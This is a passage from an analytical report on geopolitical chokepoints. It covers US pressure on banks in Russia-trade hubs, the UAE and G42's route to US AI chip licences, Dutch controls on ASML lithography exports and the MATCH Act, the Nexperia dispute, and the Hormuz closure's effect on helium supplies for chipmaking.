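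A small trading company may have no American business to lose, but its bank usually needs access to dollars, so the United States can put pressure on the bank instead. In 1982 the United States threatened turbine makers, but their governments could order them to deliver. A government would find it much harder to order its banks to accept every Russian payment, and a bank can always attribute a refusal to ordinary caution. The United States could also act without the hub government's permission, so that government had less to bargain with.

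Banks responded quickly. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports of banks in Turkey, China, the UAE and Central Asia delaying or refusing payments connected with Russia. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, told Reuters that money flows between Russia and Turkey, the UAE and Kazakhstan had declined (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, *Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*). Adeyemo was assessing his own department's policy, but Turkish trade figures also show a decline. Turkish exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to the Financial Times' *Turkey's trade with Russia drops after US pressure* (2024). That figure covers all goods, so some of the lost trade was presumably harmless.

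India's exports of listed electronic components and similar goods to Russia were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023, but reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July, Adeyemo reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat, and by September monthly exports had fallen to $7 million. The table compares this fall with changes in other hubs. The Turkish figures come from the Financial Times and the rest from Risinger and colleagues.

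| Exporter | Goods sent to Russia | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | All exports | About $3.15 billion, first quarter of 2023 | $2.1 billion, first quarter of 2024 |
| India | Listed electronic components and similar goods | $137 million, August 2024 | $7 million, September 2024 |
| Malaysia | Listed bearings, optics and similar parts | $20 million, August 2024 | Under $1 million in most months of 2025 |
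| Thailand | All listed goods | $32 million, February 2025 | No later figures |

A 95% drop in one month is hard to explain without the threat to the banks. But the trade kept growing for some weeks after the letter, and Risinger and colleagues think that Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also played a small part. Malaysia's exports collapsed after the same month, though the study mentions no specific warning to Malaysian banks. The general threat may have been enough there, or the buyers may have gone elsewhere.

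### Trade that moved to another hub

Thailand's exports reached their record fourteen months after the executive order, which suggests that pressure on one hub shifted some trade to another. S&P Global (2024) had already reported signs of this shift. It put annual growth in listed exports to Russia at 1,083% for Thailand, 200% for India and 60% for Turkey, while Kazakhstan's fell 4%. These four countries, together with China and Hong Kong, accounted for 66% of the reported trade in 2023 and 92% by July 2024.

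B4Ukraine, a coalition of civil society groups, describes goods shifting towards China and Hong Kong as Turkey, the UAE and the former Soviet states came under closer scrutiny. German companies' goods increased most on the Chinese route, while American companies' goods became less common there. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concludes that across the whole sanctions campaign against Russia, when one route closed, another usually opened. The United States sanctioned more than 6,000 parties in that campaign, including dozens of suppliers in Turkey, the UAE, India and elsewhere.

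The order does not seem to have made Chinese goods suddenly scarce either, since Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China after December 2023. Some of the order's effect may have been bank charges and delays, which customs prices don't include. The big fall in Russia's total imports had come nearly two years earlier, when the main producing countries stopped selling directly. Secondary sanctions probably changed the route of imports more than they reduced the total, but without them Russia might have recovered more of its lost imports through the hubs.

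Turkey and the UAE were weak chokepoints for this trade because so many other countries could serve as routes. Closing one hub's route could help Washington somewhat, and would help much more if the other hubs closed theirs too. No hub could demand much in return for its help when the goods might go through Thailand instead.

### G42's break with China

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Members of Congress feared that American technology would leak through its business with China. In the autumn of 2023, the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and other countries.

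G42 ended its business ties with Chinese companies that November, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The following year, it obtained licences for Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft. The break weakened G42's bargaining position, because it could hardly threaten to turn to China after removing its Chinese partners. Microsoft and Nvidia used the same threat when they lobbied against strict export rules, warning that allies would otherwise buy Chinese.

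The Emirates also signed an agreement with the United States on safeguards. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, said the agreement led to what G42 calls its "regulated technology environment". This environment has physical protections against diversion of the chips and separate controls on who can use them over a network. Both are necessary because a customer in another country can still use a chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi. Semafor reports that G42 also built its data centres with hardware from Western countries only and kept the computing systems separate from the cameras and cooling equipment.

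### From the 2025 agreement to the first chips

During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 is building Stargate UAE there, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. The Tech Capital reports that the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026.

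The announcement did not include export licences. In October 2025 the United States approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the Emirates had agreed to reciprocal investments in the United States. G42 received no approval in that round, and Semafor pointed out that it had little room to improve its offer because its safeguards already met industry standards. If stronger safeguards would not help G42 get a licence, the remaining obstacle was presumably political or financial.

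G42 (2025) announced its own approval on 20 November and promised to match in the United States whatever it built at home. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries working on AI and chip supply chains. The next month G42 set out plans for stronger safeguards, including cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the system could give American officials "total transparency" about who was using G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In May the Emirati ambassador announced that the first Nvidia chips had arrived, presumably the first under the new agreement.

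### The rules of July and November 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS, the US export-control agency, moved the UAE from two groups of restricted countries into Country Group A:5, which contains close American partners. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the same access, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The change made it easier to export satellites, military equipment and nuclear-power technology to the UAE. But BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, except for approved recipients, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

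Emirati government agencies are on the approved list, but state-owned companies do not qualify automatically. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the eight American companies on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 have approval for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. By then they must have become "U.S. companies" or applied to BIS to stay on the list. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

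A new rule took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a licence requirement for the UAE among its changes, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. This looks very similar in substance to the July rule, which had kept its chip controls partly by continuing to enforce a worldwide licence requirement against the UAE. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement, so BIS needed a separate provision to preserve the UAE's terms.

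The same rule required licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because of diversion risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not put the UAE in that group, although Emirati traders had supplied restricted goods to Russia a few years before. It warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their standing under American export controls. A state that has just joined Country Group A:5 would lose more from such a downgrade than one that was never a member.

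### What the Emirates offered

The most visible part of the Emirates' offer was a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The July rule refers to Emirati direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion" as if it had already been made, but Helberg and Semafor both describe a pledge. In Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025), the ambassador listed data centres, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals as targets for the investment. Abu Dhabi also has the cheap energy and land that American AI companies need for data centres.

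Emirati military help came to matter more in 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the July rule credited the UAE with a key role in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February. The war made US bases in the country more valuable, but it also showed the risk of putting data centres there. Strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's Emirati facilities, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

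Critics suspect a less public motive. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC report, says that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about it. The payment makes it harder to see the bargain as simply an exchange of chips for security and investment, though it does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment.

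### Whether the re-export hub mattered

The July rule calls the UAE a "critical global commercial and logistics hub" and praises its controls on the import, export and transshipment of sensitive goods. BIS keeps an export control officer there and works with local authorities to watch for diversion. This gives Washington access to the kind of information that a hub state controls and that the UAE does not publish.

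Still, the hub appears to have been a small part of the bargain. The rule puts the fight against Iran first, and the chips were going to large data centres in the UAE, not passing through to other buyers. The United States could keep them out of the country by refusing a licence. When Washington presented Pax Silica, it cited Singapore for logistics and connectivity. Varghese's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* quotes the State Department praising the UAE instead for energy, investment and technological development. Logistics appears only among the possible areas for joint projects.

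For years the UAE's trade routes counted against it because they raised fears that chips would leak to China. G42's safeguards and its break with Chinese partners reduced those fears. Helberg told Congress that when Washington raised concerns about transactions involving China, the Emirati government had worked to address them. Such cooperation seems to have been a condition for buying the chips, while the UAE's capital, energy and military support made the United States want to sell them. A country that was only a re-export hub would have had to overcome the same fears with much less to offer.

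### The April 2027 deadline

The bargain leaves the Emirates dependent on further American decisions. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that they rely on Nvidia for almost all their access to advanced chips, and that chips from AMD or Qualcomm need the same approvals. This is the same hold-up problem as with the gas pipelines, but here Abu Dhabi is the investor and Washington can change the terms.

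The clause about becoming American companies looks like an early example of its kind. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know what would satisfy it. It might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake or putting the most sensitive business under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

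The Emirates have some protection because a sudden cut-off would hurt businesses that Washington wants to help. American AI companies are building in Abu Dhabi, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to hold on to G42's status than to restructure the company. She expected the ambiguity to last as long as the United States saw commercial benefit and no evidence of risk. If BIS insists, Abu Dhabi will have to choose between control of its national AI company and that company's easy access to chips.

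## Dutch lithography machines and US pressure

Since 2019 the Dutch government has stopped the lithography firm ASML from selling one kind of machine after another to China, usually after pressure from Washington. It has done so even though the Netherlands looks much better placed to bargain than Abu Dhabi, which had to offer money, energy and military help to buy American chips. Every company that makes leading-edge chips needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can build.

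### Why ASML is so hard to replace

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating by shining light through a mask or reflecting it off one. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the fab repeats the process for each layer. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can make the most advanced chips.

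An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to 220,000°C. According to Dylan's study of Dutch bargaining power, the light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. ASML's engineers work beside the machines in customers' fabs, and some of their skills can only be learned through practice. Nikon competes with ASML only in DUV immersion machines. Canon has tried for years to stamp circuit patterns onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

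Chinese chipmakers have made more advanced chips by using DUV machines to expose each wafer several times. Only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A fab with that yield has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. Even so, the Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors this way, which is why US-Dutch talks have been mostly about DUV machines.

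### From the EUV block to the 2024 rules

The Dutch government licensed an EUV machine for China in 2018, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. Washington could not block the sale on its own because the machine contained too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, according to amuseonx's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary sympathetic to President Trump. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

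| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks the first EUV machine bound for China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking tool |
| January 2023 | Both | Agree, in an unpublished deal, to limit DUV immersion exports |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i if they will make advanced chips |
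| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for the 1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Requires licences for more measuring and inspection tools |

The Dutch acted alone in June 2023 because the EU cannot order its members to control chipmaking tools. A member state can impose its own controls for reasons of public security under Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, and the Dutch government cited that article, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how precisely a machine lines up each new layer of circuitry with the one below. Four months later Washington claimed control of machines between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres by cutting the threshold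 for American content to zero. The old threshold had protected the 2018 sale, but the United States had set it and could change it without asking the Dutch.

The Dutch adopted the same 2.4-nanometre limit in September 2024. ASML then told its shareholders that it would seek licences for these two models from The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government had regained the right to license these exports, but only by adopting a control the Americans had written.

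The December 2024 rule covered far more foreign tools, including any that contained a chip made with American technology. According to CSIS, that means practically any chip. But BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls, so the rule mainly affected machines shipped from other countries. Washington can withdraw the exemption, which rewarded Dutch cooperation.

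### What former officials told Dylan

Dylan chose these talks because a government that could not get leverage from ASML would presumably do no better with a weaker chokepoint. He coded the former officials' answers to several questions, including whether the Dutch would have restricted DUV machines when they did if the United States had not pressured them, where Dutch leverage came from, and why the United States had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner.

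The interviews supported the view that the Dutch would not have acted on that timetable by themselves. One former American official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch had reasons to wait. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and China bought 70% of the DUV immersion machines it sold that year.

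Former US officials said they could easily have applied the foreign direct product rule from the start. Some worried that allies would respond by designing American parts out of their machines, which would weaken the United States in the long run, but the main reason for waiting was the Biden administration's commitment to alliances. None of the former officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason.

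Dylan doesn't say how many people he interviewed, and he presents the work as a preview of a longer paper. The officials were all looking back on their own decisions, and people who had promised to repair alliances might naturally describe restraint as a principle. It is also hard to separate care for an ally from concern about what an unhappy ally might do. But the officials mentioned fearing that allies would design out American parts, an unflattering motive, so they were probably not hiding every calculation. That fear also suggests that the Dutch had some long-run leverage, because they could become less dependent on the United States even if they could not safely cut it off.

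### Delays, shipments and American concessions

There is evidence that the Dutch influenced American policy. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022. The restrictions hurt Lam Research most and addressed a long-standing Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, publicly called them a "down payment". One of the former officials told Dylan that they were a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly. Dylan replies that Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it also expected them to slow China down. The two motives are compatible, and the order of events suggests that the Dutch got something for their help.

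The timetable looks like another Dutch success. The Dutch rule came five months after the January 2023 deal, and in September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. China received 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. Its share of ASML's DUV immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

According to the interviews, however, the two governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance. The number of machines ASML then shipped surprised both. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences in January. The shipments are therefore stronger evidence that ASML exploited the delay than that the Dutch government won it. ASML also continued to sell models that remained legal.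 Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's chipmakers own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023.

*Managing Dual Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition* takes a more favourable view, concluding that the Dutch coordinated government and business effectively and that ASML's position and technical knowledge mattered. People Dylan interviewed similarly praised a small group of Dutch officials who could argue the technical details and worked closely with ASML. These strengths probably won the Dutch a hearing and some say over timing, but it is harder to find a case where the Dutch reversed an American decision about which machines China could buy.

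### American parts in a Dutch machine

ASML's monopoly began partly with American research. In the late 1990s an industry group led by Intel took over EUV work that the US Energy Department had been funding, and ASML received a licence to use it. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. Silicon Valley Group's former site in Connecticut is still ASML's largest research base outside Europe. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and another in San Jose develops tools that find defects in wafers.

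If the Dutch government stopped EUV deliveries to TSMC or Intel, American chip designers would suffer as their suppliers struggled to expand, but fabs could keep running their existing machines, at least until these needed servicing. The United States could respond by stopping exports of the light source, without which ASML could not build another EUV machine. ASML owns the San Diego factory that makes the light source, but American export law still applies to the factory's exports. Dylan describes the likely result as mutually assured destruction at best, even before Washington applied financial or defence pressure.

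China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If the Dutch government withheld machines from American companies and their suppliers to protect those sales, it would endanger much of the other 81%.

The Dutch could instead threaten to relax their controls on China. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that even a hint that Dutch cooperation was conditional would immediately shift the balance of leverage. This threat is more believable because ASML would gain customers if the Dutch carried it out. But the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to impose the same controls itself. It could also punish ASML directly, because the company has factories, staff and customers in America.

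van Veen, in a Leiden University thesis, proposes that ASML adds to the power the Netherlands draws from its own assets but reduces the power it gets from acting with other states. The European response to the next American proposal gives some support to the second idea.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would force allies to copy American controls on chipmaking tools. According to the Office of Senator Andy Kim, the sponsors wanted to give allies 150 days to comply. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days and sets out the procedure.

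Within 90 days, US officials would list the tools they consider chokepoints and the fabs making advanced chips in China and other "countries of concern". Diplomats would ask allies to restrict exports of the tools to anyone in those countries, and normally to refuse licences for anything going to the listed fabs. At the deadline, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had complied or name those that hadn't. The Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls on machines from the countries named. The Netherlands could avoid these controls only by making the same licensing decisions as the United States. The department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, but not in order to accept weaker allied rules. If an ally complied later, the United States could lift the controls, then restore them if the ally started granting licences too freely.

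ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China has also adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions. These decrees resemble Britain's directions in the 1982 pipeline dispute, except that the threat comes from the customer's government. If the US and China both enforce their laws, ASML could face penalties whatever it does.

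CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) argues that the Dutch damage their own security by letting ASML sell to and service Chinese firms. Opponents of tighter controls answer that sales to China pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead, and that a ban would help their Chinese rivals. Those rivals' share of tool sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

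The Dutch government has responded mainly by lobbying. In written answers to parliament in May (*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026), the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, opposed American jurisdiction over Dutch exports and defended judging each licence application on its merits. The following month, Sjoerdsma (2026) said European law offered several ways to soften the effects of such foreign measures, but would not speculate about using them. He also met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* interprets the decision to send a delegation instead of applying pressure as a sign that the United States holds the leverage.

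Other Europeans were slow to join in. Governments had hoped that Trump's interest in making chip deals would stop the bill, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report of a Politico story. When Brussels complained, the White House replied that the bill had been Congress's idea. The EU's trade commissioner said at the end of November that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed, but privately urged ministers to keep their criticism quiet. Senator Pete Ricketts, a leading sponsor, said he would not accept milder terms to protect European industry.

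The Dutch parliament and cabinet then each wrote to Congress. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unwise and unnecessary. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that he would not say whether the government might use ASML's position to apply pressure, but ruled nothing out.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Negotiators had replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. The change benefits ASML, but it also benefits American and Japanese toolmakers with even more of their business in China, so ASML's monopoly may have had little to do with it.

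The bill fits Dylan's explanation of the earlier talks. If officials held back out of regard for allies, a Congress that gives alliances less weight has little reason to do the same. But the Dutch have not yet made an explicit threat, so nobody knows how Washington would respond to one.

### Nexperia and its Chinese plant

A separate Dutch dispute in 2025 showed how much leverage a far more ordinary production step, chip packaging, can give. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that go into almost every car. Its European fabs made the wafers, but a plant in Dongguan, China, packaged about 70% of the finished chips.

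On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies, including Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, to any firm at least half-owned by them. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying he feared that its technology and production would move to China. A court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive a week later. American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from their rules, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

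China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from the Dongguan plant. The lack of a chip worth a few cents could hold up production of a car. Carmakers could in principle buy similar chips elsewhere, but they have to test and approve a new part before using it, and many had only a few weeks' stock. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and other manufacturers warned of shortages.

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed a trade truce on 30 October. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China began allowing exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after it had been in force for seven weeks. The Dutch government had legal authority over the headquarters, but the factory was in China, and the Netherlands was not a party to the truce.

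The dispute within Nexperia continued after the one between governments ended. The company's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October, so the headquarters and the Dongguan operation were each withholding something the other needed. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept the chief executive suspended.

### Taiwan's notice to South Africa

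Taiwan makes a much larger share of the world's advanced chips than the Netherlands does, but it has rarely threatened to withhold them. It came close in September 2025, after South Africa, which recognises Beijing, told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria, and downgraded the office's status. On 23 September Taiwan announced that it would require advance approval for exports of 47 types of chip product to South Africa, starting in 60 days.

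Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan, saying that South Africa had asked for talks. South Africa had not promised that the office could stay in Pretoria. South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan and could get many of them through distributors in other countries, so the restriction would have done limited harm. South African officials also pointed out that their country supplies the platinum-group metals that chipmakers use. A long dispute might also have worried Taiwan's larger customers, who would have seen it cut off a buyer over a diplomatic quarrel.

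## Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and chipmaking in 2026

When Taiwan threatened to restrict chip sales to South Africa in 2025, Taiwanese chipmakers bought most of their helium from Qatar, and Taiwan's power stations got about a third of their gas there. Qatar's helium and gas normally leave the Persian Gulf by ship through the Strait of Hormuz. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded partly by attacking ships in the strait. Qatar had supplied about a third of the world's helium, and most of that was still missing from the market in early November. Even so, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea seem to have avoided widespread stoppages.

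### Nine months of closure and escorts

The strait is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Before the war it carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its LNG.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | War begins, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard forbids ships to use the strait |
| 4 March | Iran declares the strait closed and threatens any ship that tries to pass |
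| 8 April | A temporary ceasefire is supposed to reopen the strait |
| 13 April | The US Navy starts to blockade Iranian ports |
| 4–6 May | The United States begins escorting merchant ships, then pauses for talks |
| 17 June | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum to end the war and the blockades |
| 20 June | Iran says it has closed the strait again, citing Israeli strikes in Lebanon |
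| 27 June | A centre overseen by the US Navy announces a wider route near Oman |
| 8 July | The truce collapses after Iran hits several ships |
| 25 August | American officials say they have cleared the main shipping lanes of mines |
| 10 November | Iran says it will not reopen the strait until the United States meets its conditions |

Estimates of current traffic vary widely. A tracking site showed 5.4 crossings a day at the end of November, against 84.8 before the war, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. But the site counts only ships that broadcast their position, and many now switch off their transponders to avoid attack. The US Navy recorded about 32 assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?*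 (2026). A British maritime agency's estimate that traffic is about 65% below normal is therefore probably more accurate than the 94% drop shown by the tracking site.

Oil shipments have recovered more than gas shipments. The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026) reports that crude shipments through the strait in September were around 80% of their pre-war level, while Qatar's LNG exports were below a quarter of theirs. But British monitors received more than 30 reports of attacks in October, the most in any month of the war, according to Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise*.

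### Permits, exemptions and fees

Iran let some ships through the strait. On 9 March it offered safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors, and on 6 April it let seven stranded Malaysian ships leave. It began charging for safe passage in April, and in May it set up the Persian Gulf Strait Authority to issue permits. Iran presumably also learns from the permit system who owns each ship and where it is going, and can use this information to decide which ships to stop.

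Iran enforces the system by threatening to attack ships. International Business Times reports that a Revolutionary Guard spokesman warned that any ship crossing without coordination "will certainly encounter an incident". The United States directs ships along a southern route close to Oman, and Iran considers those ships unauthorised.

A shipowner who pays may face American sanctions if the money reaches the Revolutionary Guard, which the United States has listed as a terrorist organisation since 2019. Some countries agreed to pay anyway, according to Just Security's *Taking a Toll*, while Britain and an association representing most tanker companies condemned the fees. Shipowners were in a position rather like that of the turbine makers of 1982, because one government threatened to punish them for paying and another for refusing to pay.

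Insurance against attack can cost shipowners far more than an ordinary toll. Just before the war, insuring a ship for one crossing cost between 0.2% and 0.4% of its insured value. In November an American official said that insurance for one crossing had reached $64 million, according to International Business Times' *Tanker Struck Near Oman as Traffic Stays Far Below Normal*. A supertanker carries about two million barrels of oil, worth around $185 million at that month's price, so the premium would be more than a third of the cargo's value. That must be an extreme case, because few owners would sail on such terms. Still, Iran collects none of the premiums, and higher premiums leave shipowners less willing to pay Iran as well.

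### Whether Iran may charge

The first legal question is whether the right of transit passage binds Iran, which never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Some lawyers think the right has become customary law, which also binds countries outside the convention. Others doubt this, and add that even if it has, Iran would be exempt as a persistent objector, a state that consistently opposed a rule while it was forming.

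Just Security argues that the fees are unlawful even if Iran is right about transit passage. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships hit mines off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that ships have a right of innocent passage through international straits in peacetime. Passage is innocent if it does not threaten the coastal state's peace or security. Albania could not require Britain to ask permission, and by the same reasoning Iran cannot require a permit from a neutral tanker.

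The words "in peacetime" leave Iran some legal room, since it is at war. A country at war may search ships, capture some of them or blockade an enemy, but only under strict conditions. A blockade, for example, must be formally declared and applied impartially, whereas Iran exempts friendly countries. Just Security concludes that a permanent system of permits and fees fits none of these wartime powers. Its analysis is partly motivated by concern for American strategy, but this part of the argument does not depend on that concern.

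Iran would have a better case for charging for a specific service, such as pilotage. The convention forbids charges for passage alone through territorial waters but allows charges for services to a particular ship. Denmark could cite its lights and buoys when it charged ships in the Sound. In Hormuz, however, ships that pay are mainly buying safety from Iran's own attacks.

Recognising the fees could also affect chipmaking much more directly than one would expect from a dispute over Gulf oil. Just Security warns that China might cite the precedent to claim control over traffic in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan's three gas terminals are all on its west coast, facing the strait. The Americans had made a similar argument about precedent against the Danish toll.

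### What helium does in a fab

Helium carries heat well and does not react with other materials, so fabs use it to cool wafers during etching. The wafer sits in a vacuum chamber while plasma, an electrically charged gas, removes material from its surface. The plasma heats the wafer, and the chamber has almost no air to carry the heat away. The machine therefore passes helium through the thin gap between the wafer and a cooled plate underneath. Without helium, parts of the wafer would get too hot and the etching would be uneven.

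Engineers also use helium to test vacuum chambers for leaks. They spray it around the outside, and a detector on the inside picks up any atoms that get in. Helium atoms are small enough to pass through gaps that would stop most other gases.

At Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, 40% to 50% of the machines use helium, and they use it in hundreds of production steps, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. Neon could replace helium for some cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist told Marketplace in *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A fab can redesign a process to use less helium, but that takes time.

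Long-distance shippers move helium as a liquid at −269°C. Their insulated containers can hold it for 35 to 48 days, according to Fortune (2026). After that, it warms, turns back into gas and escapes through safety valves. Sailing directly from Qatar to Taiwan takes about two weeks, so a container that waited a month at the strait might arrive with little helium left. The war also trapped about 200 of these containers in the Middle East. Each costs around $1 million, and suppliers keep few spares, so buyers who found helium elsewhere could not always find containers to ship it.

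Helium is easier to store as a gas than as a liquid. With good seals, a store may lose only 0.1% to 1% a month, an industry consultant says in the Báo Hà Tĩnh article. Some suppliers keep large reserves in underground salt caverns. A fab can therefore hold a useful buffer stock of gas, though it cannot keep a container of liquid helium for half a year.

### How exposed Taiwan and South Korea were

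Taiwan's chipmakers had come to rely much more on Qatar for rare gases before the war. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of their imports of these gases in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Simorre's figure for helium alone is similar, at 86%. Barclays put the Gulf states' combined share of Taiwan's helium lower, at 69%, but that figure is for 2024. It put their share of South Korea's helium at 55% in 2025, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*.

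Chipmaking uses roughly 10% to 20% of the world's helium, and producers outside Qatar made several times what the chip industry needed. Chipmakers could therefore buy from those producers, but they had to outbid other users and get the helium delivered before their stocks ran out.

### Damaged plants and a closed strait

Almost all of Qatar's helium comes from the natural gas it processes at Ras Laffan, an industrial city on the coast. Iran attacked Ras Laffan more than once, so accounts of the attacks give different dates.

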